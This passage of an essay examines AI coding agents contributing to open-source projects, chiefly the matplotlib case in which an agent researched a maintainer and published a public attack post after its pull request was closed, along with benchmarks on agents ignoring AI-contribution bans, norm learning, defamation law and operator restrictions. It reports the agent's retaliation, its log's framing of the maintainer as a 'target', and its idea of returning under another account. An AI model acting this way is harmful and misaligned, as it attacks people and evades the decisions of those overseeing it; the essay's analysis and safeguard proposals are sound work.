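In another small experiment, by contrast, Anthropic's larger models stopped more often than its smaller ones. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports that when researchers removed information a task required, Opus stopped and said it was blocked in all eight runs and Fable in six. The smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, did so in two and one. OpenAI's GPT-5 carried on in all eight. Eight runs per model are few, and missing information is a different reason to stop from a ban, but the results give some hope that more capable models needn't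 be worse at stopping.

### Limits of the benchmark, and newer models

The samples in RepoComplianceBench are too small to show that agents never withdraw or hand off. GPT-5.5 did not withdraw in any of 30 attempts, but its true rate could be as high as 11.6%, since an agent with that rate would have about a 2.5% chance of producing that result. Zero hand-offs in nine runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 33.6%. Even these rates would be too low for a project to depend on.

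The setting also differs from real contribution in ways that could affect whether agents hold back. The agents prepared a pull request in a sandbox but did not open it, so a cautious agent might reasonably have treated the result as a draft for its user to consider. The paper describes the feedback in one place as a request to fix the submission and elsewhere as a request to withdraw it. If the message used the word "fix", some agents may have thought a better patch would be enough. There was no maintainer to repeat the refusal or to close the request, as happened at matplotlib.

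The bugs were simple, and the researchers chose the project for the agent. An OpenClaw agent told only to find bugs can choose from thousands of projects, so it would lose little by skipping one with a ban. It might therefore obey a ban more readily than an agent assigned a single issue, but the benchmark didn't test this.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this test. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), Dang, Goh and colleagues tested a later group of models in the autumn, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects into 823 automatic checks and ran four models, each in two agent programs, on 500 bug-fixing tasks.

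In one setting, the prompt included the location of the project's rules and an instruction to consult them before starting. But agents tried to fetch the rules in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the text in 12.6%, partly because of technical failures such as cut-off output. Attempt rates varied widely between models. In one of the agent programs, GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.8%.

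In the other setting, the researchers put the rules in a local file, which agents opened in 91.6% of runs. Compliance with rules on AI contributions rose from 15.3% to 26.6% in one agent program and from 20.6% to 30.7% in the other. These were the lowest rates of any category. Compliance with code style rules was around 85% in both settings. Agents often left out required disclosures even when they had the rules.

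Some of that failure was unavoidable. Eighteen of the checks, mostly from AI policies, concern human involvement, such as requiring a person to certify that they have read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't truthfully certify this, and the checks can't record a pass for it. The AI category has only 37 rules, so this could lower its score considerably. For an unattended agent, such a requirement is effectively a restraint rule, because the only honest way to comply is to stop and find a person.

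RepoComplianceBench tested whether an agent would decline a task or withdraw a finished patch, but Dang and colleagues did not. No later study appears to have repeated that test, so it is unknown whether newer models would give up a contribution when a project tells them to.

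## How agents misread unwritten norms and the harm they do

Contribution rules cover only part of what a project expects from outsiders. They don't need to forbid publishing an attack on a maintainer for closing a pull request, because nearly everyone already knows not to do that. An agent that breaks such a norm may not know it, may know it but misunderstand its purpose, or may foresee how its action will affect someone and not treat that as a reason to stop. More information could help an agent that doesn't know the norm, but it would do little for one that already has the information and misreads it.

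Here, "knowing" a norm means only that it was in the agent's prompt or that the model could state it.

### What the agent's log records

Rathbun's log of the matplotlib dispute, *Two Hours of War*, reads like a progress report, with headings for what the agent did, what it learned, the obstacles and the next steps. Under "Counterattack", Rathbun lists a "scathing" blog post and a comment linking to "the takedown", and ends with "Made it a permanent public record". Rathbun labels the commands for looking up Shambaugh's account and contributions "Research the target". The lessons include "Fight back" and "Research is weaponizable", which Rathbun explains as using a contributor's history to highlight hypocrisy.

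The log is accurate about the post's effects. The post stayed online, the research gave the agent material to use against Shambaugh, and some readers took the agent's side. But the log lists all of this as progress. The only obstacles in its list are a command that needed its full path, a wrong web address in the first comment, and confusion between two folders. Elsewhere, the closed pull request is labeled "Obstacle encountered", as if the refusal were another technical fault. The log has no entry for the effect on Shambaugh or for the chance that the agent had misunderstood him.

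In the log, the agent justifies its public posts by saying that they document "bad behavior" and that nobody should accept discrimination quietly. If Shambaugh had been shutting people out to protect his ego, a lasting record of it might have been a public service. The agent's approval of the harm therefore depended on why it thought he had closed the pull request, so misreading his purpose was the more basic fault.

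A false theory doesn't excuse everything. Even a fair complaint about discrimination wouldn't need guesses about someone's insecurity, and anyone should check that an accusation is true before permanently posting it about a named person. The log, which may be incomplete, shows commands that retrieved Shambaugh's record and the comments on the pull request, but none that opened matplotlib's contribution rules.

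The log is also unreliable as a record of why the agent acted. A model wrote it afterward for a blog that the operator had told the agent to keep. Once a story is titled "Two Hours of War", words like "target" and "counterattack" are likely to follow, whatever led to the original post. The agent's apology, dated the same day, judged the same actions the opposite way. These texts show what the model could write about the attack, not what caused it. The actions in the log are better evidence, because GitHub's public record confirms several of them.

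Shambaugh once suggested that the agent might have interpreted the refusal as an attack on its identity and its goal of being helpful. The log is consistent with that explanation, but also with an agent that was following the familiar pattern of an angry blog post.

### The norms the agent missed

At first, the agent may not have known that an easy task can be more valuable for teaching a newcomer than for the code it produces. Matplotlib's guide said only that good first issues were particularly suited to new contributors, and the log records the issue's number but not its label. Ignorance can't explain what happened after the pull request was closed. The log quotes Shambaugh's comment that the issue was for human contributors, and that comment also pointed to the discussion where the project had explained its reasons.

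From this, the agent concluded in its log that the decision was "Purely based on contributor identity." That is true, but the agent missed why identity mattered. The task was like an exercise that a teacher sets for students to learn from, so even a good answer from somebody else would not serve its purpose.

The log also includes the complaint that there was "No technical review", but maintainers don't need a technical reason to reject a request, and they often have other reasons. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected agent requests by hand. Technical failures accounted for 35.7% of the rejections, and workflow reasons, such as duplicates and inactivity, for 31.2%. The remaining third had too little evidence to classify.

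In the sample used by *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejected pull requests had no clear feedback explaining why. Shambaugh's comment was short, but it gave more explanation than most of those contributors received.

A closed pull request is normally final unless the contributor can persuade the project to reopen it. In its log, the agent listed "appealing to matplotlib maintainers" as a next step if the gatekeeping continued, so the model had produced the right procedure but put it after the public attack. The agent made a similar mistake at PySCF when it considered reopening its request from another account. The maintainer was objecting to the agent, so a new account would not have answered the objection.

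Agents are least likely to be ignorant of the norm that criticism should address a decision, not a volunteer's character. In the log, the agent reduced Shambaugh's reasons to "ego and insecurity", but within a day it apologized and called its response "personal and unfair", so it evidently could state the norm. Its SOUL.md even contained a crude version of it.

### Learning a norm from other people's reactions

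Newcomers to a project usually learn its unwritten norms by watching how others behave and what gets them into trouble. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do the same. It placed a model in a simulated community, such as a café or a clothing store laid out on a grid, with errands to complete and a hidden norm to discover. The norm might forbid using a certain door or require people to queue in a zigzag. The simulation allowed violations but marked the offender with a red X that everyone could see.

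Each model had 200 steps to work out the norm. The researchers then tested it in new episodes, where success meant finishing the errands without any violations. Across 50 norms, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. People reached 88.0%, but that figure uses the best performance seen on each norm, so it overstates how well a typical person would do.

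The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief about which moves the norm prohibited while other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. It revised the belief only after a sanction for its own move.

When an agent learns unwritten norms from its own mistakes on GitHub, each violation takes up a maintainer's time. If the agent at matplotlib had only its own mistakes to learn from, it would have had little experience to draw on. Larson thought, based on the agent's website, that it published the attack within four days of being deployed.

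Li and colleagues made the norms in *NormGym* arbitrary so that models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The experiment therefore tests how models handle unfamiliar norms, but not whether they understand what a norm is for. Its sanctions are also immediate and unambiguous, unlike a volunteer's terse comment. In *NormGym* an agent can always follow the norm and still finish its errands, whereas a ban on AI contributions requires it to give up the task. This may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly once it knew the norm, while coding agents disobey written bans.

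### How agents respond to reviewers

Coding agents tend to do well when a reviewer asks for a specific change. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests to 2,807 popular repositories. Projects had merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6%, and the rest were still open. The researchers also read 60 requests closely, half of them merged, and identified the main reason for each outcome.

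| What decided the outcome | Requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete feedback followed by targeted revisions | 32 | 30 |
| Disagreement over design | 10 | 0 |
| Incomplete solution | 7 | 0 |
| Process or policy | 3 | 0 |
| Other causes | 8 | 0 |

An agent can satisfy a request for another test by writing one, but if the objection is that the task was meant for beginners, no change to the code can answer it and the agent should stop. However, there are only three policy cases, and the result partly follows from the categories, because the researchers chose each one to explain an outcome they could already see. The dataset also doesn't separate unattended agents from agents directed by a person, so people may have guided many of the good revisions.

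In the larger sample, pull requests were less likely to succeed when the contributor used a force push during review, which replaces a branch's history with a new version. This points to another norm that an agent could easily miss. Nachuma and Zibran suggest that force pushes disrupt reviewers' understanding of the change, though some projects require contributors to tidy their history this way.

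In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026), a contributor to Apache DataFusion, asks people to leave an agent's failed attempts visible in the commit history, because he usually takes a single neat commit as a sign that nobody checked the output. An agent may see removing those attempts as good practice.

Some agents also handle explicit instructions badly. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected agent pull requests by hand and found cases in which agents misunderstood or ignored reviewers' instructions even after several rounds of feedback. More often, in 228 cases (38%), no human reviewer meaningfully engaged with the pull request.

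*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a pull request that a project closed automatically because the contributor never answered concerns about the implementation. Such silence breaks the expectation that whoever submits code will discuss it, though it does far less damage than an attack.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared review conversations from 300 projects, including 6,519 in which a person reviewed an agent's code. Reviews between humans led to related code changes more often than conversations involving agents. Agents may have acted on more comments than this result suggests, because the researchers counted a change only if it survived into the merged code. If a project closed the pull request without merging it, the agent's changes didn't count, even if it had done everything the reviewer asked.

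These studies stop tracking a pull request once the project merges or closes it, so they can't show how often an agent retaliates, reopens its work elsewhere or accepts the decision.

An agent can also harm a review by replying too quickly. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb complains that his comments often get what look like unedited AI responses within minutes. He learns little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors learn much either. He used to prioritize newcomers as an investment in the community, but now reviews their work after work from users and established contributors.

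*Who Pays the Review Cost?* found similar changes in a survey of 239 people with code-review experience. Of the 195 who gave usable answers about communication, 27.7% described a shift from mentoring towards a more transactional tone when reviewing AI-written requests. One respondent said that reviews of AI work could be "totally blunt" because there was no author to teach. A reviewer who mistakes a beginner's clumsy patch for AI output may treat the beginner the same way.

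### The case for judging only the code

The agent's slogan, "Judge the code, not the coder", has a better defence than the one in its blog post. A correct patch benefits matplotlib's users whoever wrote it. Reviewers can read the code and run the tests, whereas the author's identity is only an indirect clue to quality.

Judging people by identity has also caused unfairness in open source. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Terrell and colleagues that found different acceptance patterns depending on whether a contributor's gender was identifiable. A project that closes pull requests from agents that identify themselves also gives operators a reason to hide that their agents are AI. Fuqua expects most agents to be less open about being AI than Rathbun was.

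Some experienced developers lean towards this view. Matt (apparently WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg) wrote in the post *Misaligned PRs* that he "probably would have accepted the original PR", though he also wondered whether anyone could license AI-written code.

Todd Rinaldo makes a fuller case in *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), about using AI to maintain Perl modules. Packagers at Gentoo, a Linux distribution, nearly banned his modules because they assumed he was publishing unreviewed AI code. He asked critics to look at the changes, test results and review comments, and tell him if anything specific was wrong. That is a reasonable request from a known maintainer who will answer for the result, but it doesn't settle what a project owes an agent whose operator nobody can find.

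Of the 128 people in the survey who gave usable answers about human effort and AI-written code, 22 (17.2%) wanted reviewers to apply the same standards whatever tool the author had used. One of them set a similar condition, saying it didn't matter who had typed the code as long as the contributor had worked to understand it and ensure its quality. Someone can hold this view and still refuse code that no person has examined.

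### Why maintainers also consider the sender

The slogan is hard to follow in practice because a maintainer has to review code to find out whether it has merit. Maintainers with more requests than time must decide what to review before they know which patches are good. Lamb therefore gives priority to people who use the software, have contributed before, have approval from other contributors or have established GitHub accounts. He admits that this makes it harder for newcomers to build a record. His ranking will miss some good patches, but reviewing requests in the order they arrive makes regular contributors wait weeks for a response.

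An agent's patch may also be worth less to a project than it appears. Saucer points out that he could have given the same issue to an agent himself. One day he had three pull requests for the same problem, all apparently raw AI output. The project was already short of reviewers, and the three patches made the shortage worse.

Maintainers Tim Hoffmann and Shambaugh defended reserving easy tasks for beginners, but Lamb, another maintainer, thinks open source has become much less valuable as a way to learn, because AI tools teach well and overworked maintainers respond slowly. Older research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* gives some support to doubts about whether helping beginners is worth the effort. It found that casual contributors made up 48.98% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.73% of commits. Those figures don't measure how many regular maintainers began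 with a small task, and projects label such tasks in the hope that some beginners will become maintainers.

The argument from accountability concerns who will maintain code after it is merged. In the same survey, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence, before reviewing AI-written code, that a known human would maintain it. An unattended agent might answer questions for months, or its operator might switch it off the next day.

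Still, reviewers cared more about how a newcomer behaved during the review than about reputation. When they rated what made an AI-written pull request from a newcomer credible, 82.4% gave high importance to a professional response to initial feedback, while 23.4% did so for an active GitHub profile. The slogan leaves out this behavior. By that standard, the agent's post after the refusal was a good reason not to accept its code.

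### Which disagreements evidence can settle

The evidence on whether reviewers are prejudiced against agent-written pull requests is mixed. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that reviewers' comments expressed less anger and disgust towards agent-written requests than towards human ones. But reviewers can be polite and still treat requests unequally. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* found seven reasons for rejection that appeared only with agent requests, including a lack of confidence in AI.

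In the survey, 23.0% of respondents said they would probably accept a human's performance change without further explanation if it had passed automated tests, and 12.1% said the same of an AI's. The researchers call such gaps an upper limit on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI specifically mentioned a human explanation and always came second. Most reviewers would have wanted an explanation of a change like the one to matplotlib, whether a human or an AI had sent it.

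Reviewers may also treat AI work more strictly because of their experience with the code. *More Code, Less Reuse* found nearly twice as much redundancy in agent-written changes as in human ones, often in code that looked correct and passed tests. A reviewer who checks AI work more closely for this reason may be unfair to a particular patch, but doesn't necessarily feel threatened by AI.

Evidence could also show how much time reviews take, how many beginners come back after a first contribution, and whether a speed-up works on other machines. Matplotlib's maintainers eventually answered the last question and decided against the change, but their answer didn't settle whether they should have closed the pull request if the code had been excellent.

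Whether a project should accept an agent's patch or keep the task for a beginner depends on how much it values a small improvement for its users compared with a beginner's chance to learn, and on how far volunteers may choose whom they spend their time helping. It doesn't depend on whether an AI can suffer discrimination, since users would benefit from good code even if its author had no rights. The agent nevertheless proposed in its log to build a case for "AI contributor rights". Matplotlib kept the task for a beginner, but a project with few newcomers and many neglected bugs could reasonably take the patch.

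## How an agent's public conduct exposes its operator

The title of the attack post included Scott Shambaugh's name. The agent's operator waited six days to come forward, and did so without giving a name. Running an agent under its own account hides the operator's identity, but the agent's posts can contain clues to it and may make the operator responsible for harm.

### Clues in a public account

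Commits are often the most revealing part of a coding account. Git, the program most projects use to record changes, stores an author name, an email address and a time with each commit. The time includes the computer's offset from universal time, which can help narrow down where the computer is. The AI Village agents found developers' email addresses in public commits, and anyone can search an agent's commits in the same way. If an operator runs an agent on their everyday computer, Git's settings may already contain their real name, and Git may add it to every commit the agent makes. Rathbun's operator reduced this risk by using a separate virtual machine and separate accounts.

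Activity times were little help in finding the operator. People usually stop posting while they sleep, which hints at their time zone, but Rathbun's account was active day and night.

The profile identified the account as an AI agent but did not reveal who ran it. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog ran a reverse image search on the profile photo and found that it showed Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. The photo fits OpenClaw's lobster theme, but any OpenClaw user could have chosen it.

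A model wrote most of the account's text, so the wording reveals less about the operator than human-written text would. The later statement, with its spelling mistakes and wandering style, is a better sample of the operator's own writing. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic but hasn't disclosed them because he didn't think a witch hunt would be productive.

A commenter on Hacker News argued that GitHub could identify the operator if it wanted to or a court ordered it to. GitHub may have less identifying information than this suggests, because a free account requires a valid email address but not a real name. US courts also usually want some evidence that a claim has merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker.

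### The appeal to the owner

Before anyone had claimed the agent, Shambaugh publicly asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether it was theirs. An operator who rarely looked at their agent's output might not have known that it was.

He offered to accept an anonymous reply but asked for proof of ownership. The owner would send him a unique key, then post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts. Only someone who controlled the account could do both, so he could confirm he had reached the right person without learning their name.

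The operator eventually published a statement on the agent's website, first saying that a human had typed it and then, "I'm not going to tell you who I am." Access to the website is good evidence that the writer controlled the agent, but a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that an agent could have written the statement too.

The operator thought giving their own name wouldn't add much value. Several people in the discussion disagreed, since the agent had attacked a real person by name and the operator was avoiding the same exposure. Others thought the operator had been negligent but defended the operator's anonymity because they expected death threats against the operator. Shambaugh wrote in the thread that the affair had "completely upended my life".

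One commenter suggested that the operator could identify themselves to Shambaugh privately and remain anonymous to everyone else. Shambaugh could then have held someone responsible without making that person a target for the public. This evidently didn't happen, since he later described the operator as anonymous and unverifiable.

### What GitHub's terms require

GitHub's current terms of service took effect on 27 April 2026, after the matplotlib episode. They prohibit bots from registering accounts but let a person set up a "machine account" solely for automated tasks. That person must accept the terms and provide a valid email address. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

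The current terms allow each person one free machine account in addition to a free personal one. Rathbun had raised the possibility in its log of reopening its PySCF pull request from a different account. Opening a second free machine account to do that would breach those terms.

Users are also responsible for their content and any harm that results from it. They agree to cover GitHub's costs, including legal fees, if someone sues GitHub over their activity. GitHub's acceptable-use policies prohibit defamation, harassment, posting someone's personal information without consent, and inauthentic automated activity.

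Under these terms, the operator is almost certainly accountable to GitHub for what the agent posts there, but the terms don't give a maintainer an easy remedy. GitHub decides whether to remove content or suspend an account, and it warns in its summary of the terms that it won't get involved in disputes between users. Losing an account may also matter very little to an anonymous operator, who can register again with another email address, even if the terms forbid it.

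### What a defamation claim would need

Shambaugh has called the agent's post defamatory, but no court appears to have considered it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), a defamation plaintiff in the United States must prove that a false and defamatory statement of fact reached at least one other person, that the defendant was at fault, and that damage resulted.

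Proving a false statement of fact could be the hardest requirement to meet. The agent was right about why Shambaugh closed the pull request, and a court might treat its remarks about his insecurity as opinion. A commenter on Hacker News asked whether the post contained any false factual statements. Shambaugh says the post presented hallucinated details as facts, but to support a claim he would have to identify particular ones and show that they were damaging.

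Publication would be much easier to prove, because the post was on a public website and the agent linked to it from the pull request. Some readers also seem to have believed it, since they took the agent's side.

This is an important difference from *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued over a false allegation that ChatGPT generated for a journalist. OpenAI won in May 2025. The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have understood the output as stating actual facts (Tedone, 2026, *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI*).

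A notice that an AI wrote the post wouldn't necessarily protect an operator. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) notes that US law has long allowed claims over damaging assertions even when it was clear they might be false. But OpenAI's warnings to users helped it in *Walters*, so a prominent notice could still help.

How much fault a claimant must prove depends partly on who they are. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

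The court treated Walters as a public figure because of his radio programme and large audience. Shambaugh had no comparable prominence before the attack. A Hacker News commenter suggested that Shambaugh's blog posts and interviews might have made him a public figure for this controversy, but those were responses to the attack. Courts are wary of letting a defendant rely on attention that the disputed statement created.

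An operator who never read the post could deny actual malice, since they didn't know what the agent had written. But failing to read it could be evidence of negligence, especially after they had told the agent to answer comments without asking first.

Operators might also rely on the court's reasoning in *Walters*. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the court's conclusion that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". The court was concerned that OpenAI would otherwise be liable however carefully it tried to reduce errors. This reasoning helps an operator who took precautions against harmful posts more than one who took none.

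Damages could be another difficulty. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Walters admitted he hadn't suffered any. He also couldn't recover punitive damages, because Georgia law required him to request a correction or retraction first. Shambaugh has described serious disruption and many hours of work, but he wrote on Hacker News that he didn't expect lasting damage.

A business may find loss easier to prove. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a suit by the solar company Wolf River Electric over Google's AI-generated search summaries, which included a false claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts, and it seeks more than $100 million.

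### Whether "the agent wrote it" is an answer

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, reproduced by Public.Law). Someone running an OpenClaw agent is using AI, and may also be modifying it when they rewrite its persona.

The provision doesn't make the operator automatically liable. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the operator can dispute causation, argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable or offer evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". An operator couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent's autonomy, but could argue that nobody would expect an agent told to fix scientific software to attack a volunteer. That argument was more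 plausible in February 2026 than it is now, after so much publicity.

California already held people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, as the state Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. Neither rule would help a claimant unless California law applied, which isn't certain when nobody knows where the operator lives. Under GitHub's terms, California law governs its agreement with users, but that doesn't settle which law governs a maintainer's claim against an operator.

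Canadian courts might consider how the operator configured the agent. Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* suggests that an individual could be liable if they gave an autonomous agent objectives or rules that made it more likely to defame someone. Under that approach, the combative lines in Rathbun's SOUL.md and evidence of who wrote them would both be relevant.

HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), a commentary on the matplotlib case, distinguishes responsibility for a harmful statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce one. It favours the latter when no human decided what the agent would say. Grimmelmann, in *The Defamation Machine*, asks whether legal ideas of meaning and knowledge make sense for a computer system. Holding the operator responsible for running the system suits unattended agents well, because a court could examine what the operator knew and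 did, including any precautions, without having to decide whether a model can know that a statement is false.

In July 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026), Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms. A claimant might then be able to sue the firm as well as the person behind the agent. Depending on its rules, the structure could also shield that person, much as an ordinary company can shield its owners.

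No US court appears to have ruled on an individual operator's liability for defamation by an unattended agent. Both leading cases concern companies that built chatbots. In the more recent one, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a suit over 22 allegedly false statements by Google's AI products. The decision was preliminary. Google had accepted, for that motion only, that an AI's output could be defamatory, and Starbuck had to show only that success was possible.

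### The six days after the post

Not knowing about the attack post in advance is the operator's best excuse for it, but doesn't excuse their decision to leave the agent running. By their own account, the agent told them about negative feedback after it had linked to the post, and they replied that it should act more professionally. They haven't made clear when they first read the post or explained why they left the agent running. Shambaugh thinks they were too interested in their experiment to stop it.

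Leaving an agent running after a complaint could also make later claims easier to prove. Starbuck says he had complained publicly about false statements since December 2023, and that Google's legal department received his written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his suit date from 14 August or later. Adams accepted that if the responsible people at Google knew about the problem and did nothing, this could be evidence of actual malice. The same reasoning might apply to an operator who learned that an agent had published a false attack and then let it publish another.

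Rathbun isn't known to have published a second attack on an individual, so a claim would have to concern the original post. Anything the operator learned after the agent wrote that post is weaker evidence of what they knew at the time. The post stayed online, and Adams notes that courts have sometimes inferred actual malice from a refusal to retract. But US courts generally treat a web page as published once, when it first appears, so leaving it up doesn't usually create a new claim. Shambaugh's later request that GitHub preserve the account as a public record could also complicate a complaint that the operator should have deleted everything.

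Outside court, these six days may matter more than the original post. The operator may not have expected the attack, but it gave them a specific reason to pause the agent and check what it was doing. Even if they wanted to continue the experiment, they could have stopped it from posting publicly while they investigated.

The operator also avoided accepting that harm had occurred, writing, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," as quoted by The Decoder. Shambaugh had already described the harm in detail, so the "if" was hard to justify. He calls the apology half-hearted. One person on Hacker News was more sympathetic, saying that the operator had apologised to him directly and seemed to regret the agent's behaviour. The operator also wrote to the agent that they had "had good intentions, but things just didn't work out".

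### Operators' private material

An agent can also expose its operator by posting private information. OpenClaw includes a description of the user in the model's prompt, and the model may write public comments from that same prompt. An agent with access to the operator's files could copy more private information into a bug report. For example, it might paste an error log that contains a username or an access key, or a code sample from an unpublished project.

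Rathbun isn't known to have leaked its operator's personal data. The operator said the isolated machine and separate accounts protected them. This protection is stronger than the instruction in SOUL.md not to leak private material, because an agent can't post a file it can't access. But it doesn't cover anything the operator tells the agent directly.

The agent published some of its private questions to the operator in its log, including the one about returning to PySCF from another account. This made public a possible attempt to get around a maintainer's objection before the operator had agreed to it. An operator who asks an agent to blog about everything it does may be creating evidence against themselves.

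A Hacker News commenter saw a double standard in the operator's precautions, which protected the operator from the agent but did nothing for the people it might harm.

### Making agents traceable

Shambaugh wants rules for identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. He argues that reputation keeps people honest only if others can connect an action to someone who bears the consequences. Blocking or shaming an agent achieves little when its operator can edit, copy or replace it. In The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, he extends the argument to hiring, journalism and the courts, which also depend on tracing actions to real people.

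A maintainer who wants an agent to stop needs a way to reach its operator, but doesn't need the operator's legal name. A private contact address would often be enough, and Shambaugh's method of posting a key could confirm that the person who replied controlled the agent. Suing the operator normally requires knowing who they are. A rule designed only to stop runaway agents could therefore protect operators' privacy much better than one designed to support lawsuits.

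Publishing operators' names would expose people whose agents had done nothing wrong, and some developers use pseudonyms for good reasons. A platform could instead keep names confidential and disclose them only under a court order. That would reduce the risk of mass online harassment, but the platform would have to hold records that someone could steal or misuse.

Enforcement would be difficult even with the platform's cooperation. An undisclosed agent can look like any other contributor, so tracing every agent might require the platform to verify human users too. Verifying only declared agents would mainly burden honest operators and encourage others to hide that their agents are AI.

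Shambaugh acknowledges that safeguards at the large AI companies can't control open models running on people's own computers. Agents running on those models still need an account to post on GitHub, so platforms can enforce a tracing rule better than model providers can. But an agent could publish an attack on a website hosted elsewhere.

Account records can also point to the wrong person. The contributor whose account caused trouble at Fedora said someone had stolen their login details. If that was true, an accurate record of who owned the account would have led investigators to the victim.

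## Checks that stop an agent before or after it posts

Tracing an operator helps only after an agent has caused trouble, but operators can prevent much of that trouble by limiting what the agent may do, and projects can screen what they receive. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from projects' reports on their own measures and from the record of what the agent did.

### What an operator can restrict

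Rathbun's operator didn't limit which scientific projects the agent could approach. An operator could instead list a few projects whose rules they had read, and set up the software around the model to reject commands aimed at any other repository. The model would then not have to find or interpret any project's policy. The list could still be wrong. Matplotlib's guide didn't mention agents in February, so an operator who read only the guide might have included Matplotlib.

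An agent that fixes bugs needs to write to its own fork, but it doesn't need to open pull requests, comment or run a blog. Its operator can give it a login that works only on the fork and withhold the login for public posts. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes strict permissions for an agent that merges routine updates to a company's third-party code. The agent can use only a short list of tools, and its copy of the code is read-only. It never holds a password or key; a server adds the credential to each request after it leaves the agent's sandbox.

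Separating permission to write code from permission to publish takes some care on GitHub, because a website can be a repository. Rathbun's website had a repository, so write access to all of the account's repositories may have been enough to publish the attack.

Operators can also approve posts before they go out. In *Anti-patterns*, Willison says that whoever submits an agent's code should review it first, because otherwise they are delegating that work to other people. The same reasoning applies to an agent's public statements, especially those about a person. The software could hold any text containing a name or username until the operator had read it. But a search for names would miss a post about "the maintainer who closed my pull request", and it would stop many harmless replies. The operator might also approve an unfair post because they were careless or agreed with it.

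Waiting for approval slows an agent down. Bob's *Earning Merge Authority* (2026), a post by an AI agent about its own work, reports that half of the agent's sessions ended with its tasks stuck waiting for its creator's review. That share fell to 20% once the agent could merge its own changes to documentation, tests and test settings. An operator could exempt these low-risk changes from review and still read every post about a person, which a bug-fixing agent should rarely need to write.

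As a last restriction on the operator's side, the software would block the agent from contacting a project again after a maintainer closes its request or asks it to go away. The block would stay until the operator lifted it. Palisadoes, an open-source organisation, lists frequent closing of pull requests for the same issue as an unwelcome result of automation. A block might also have cut short the argument over the Anaconda patch at Fedora. It has to apply to the whole project, not just one account, or the agent could return under another name.

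Some pull requests are closed on friendly terms, such as with AiiDA's offer of a co-author credit. A blocked agent couldn't accept such an offer, but its operator could. AI Village's agents complied when Sage, their operator, banned unsolicited emails and GitHub comments, which is some evidence that agents will obey a stop from their own operator.

### The matplotlib sequence with these checks

The table shows where each restriction would have halted Rathbun, assuming that software enforced it.

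| Restriction | Where the agent would have halted | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A list of approved projects | Before it forked matplotlib, unless the operator had listed the library | A dispute at a listed project |
| No permission to open pull requests or comment | With the fix finished in its fork | The operator could have submitted the fix without checking the discussion under the issue |
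| No permission to publish on the website | With the attack written but not online | The agent could have put the attack in a comment, if it could still comment |
| Approval for any post that names a person | With the attack waiting for the operator | The operator could have approved it |
| A stop after a refusal | When Shambaugh closed the request, before the two comments linking to the attack | A post on the agent's own website, if the stop covered only contact with the project |

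Only the first two checks would have spared Shambaugh from dealing with the pull request. None of the five would necessarily have stopped the agent from researching him, because anyone can read a public profile. The stop after a refusal would prevent the attack on its own only if it ended the whole task, including any writing about the people involved.

Every restriction in the table would have taken some of the operator's time or somewhat limited the experiment, whereas relying on maintainers to block the account left the burden to volunteers.

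### An agent that leaves the merge to a person

The AI SDK, an open-source library for building AI applications, has a working system in which agents prepare changes and a person makes the final decision. Its maintainers work at Vercel, a cloud-hosting company. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) follows one request through the system.

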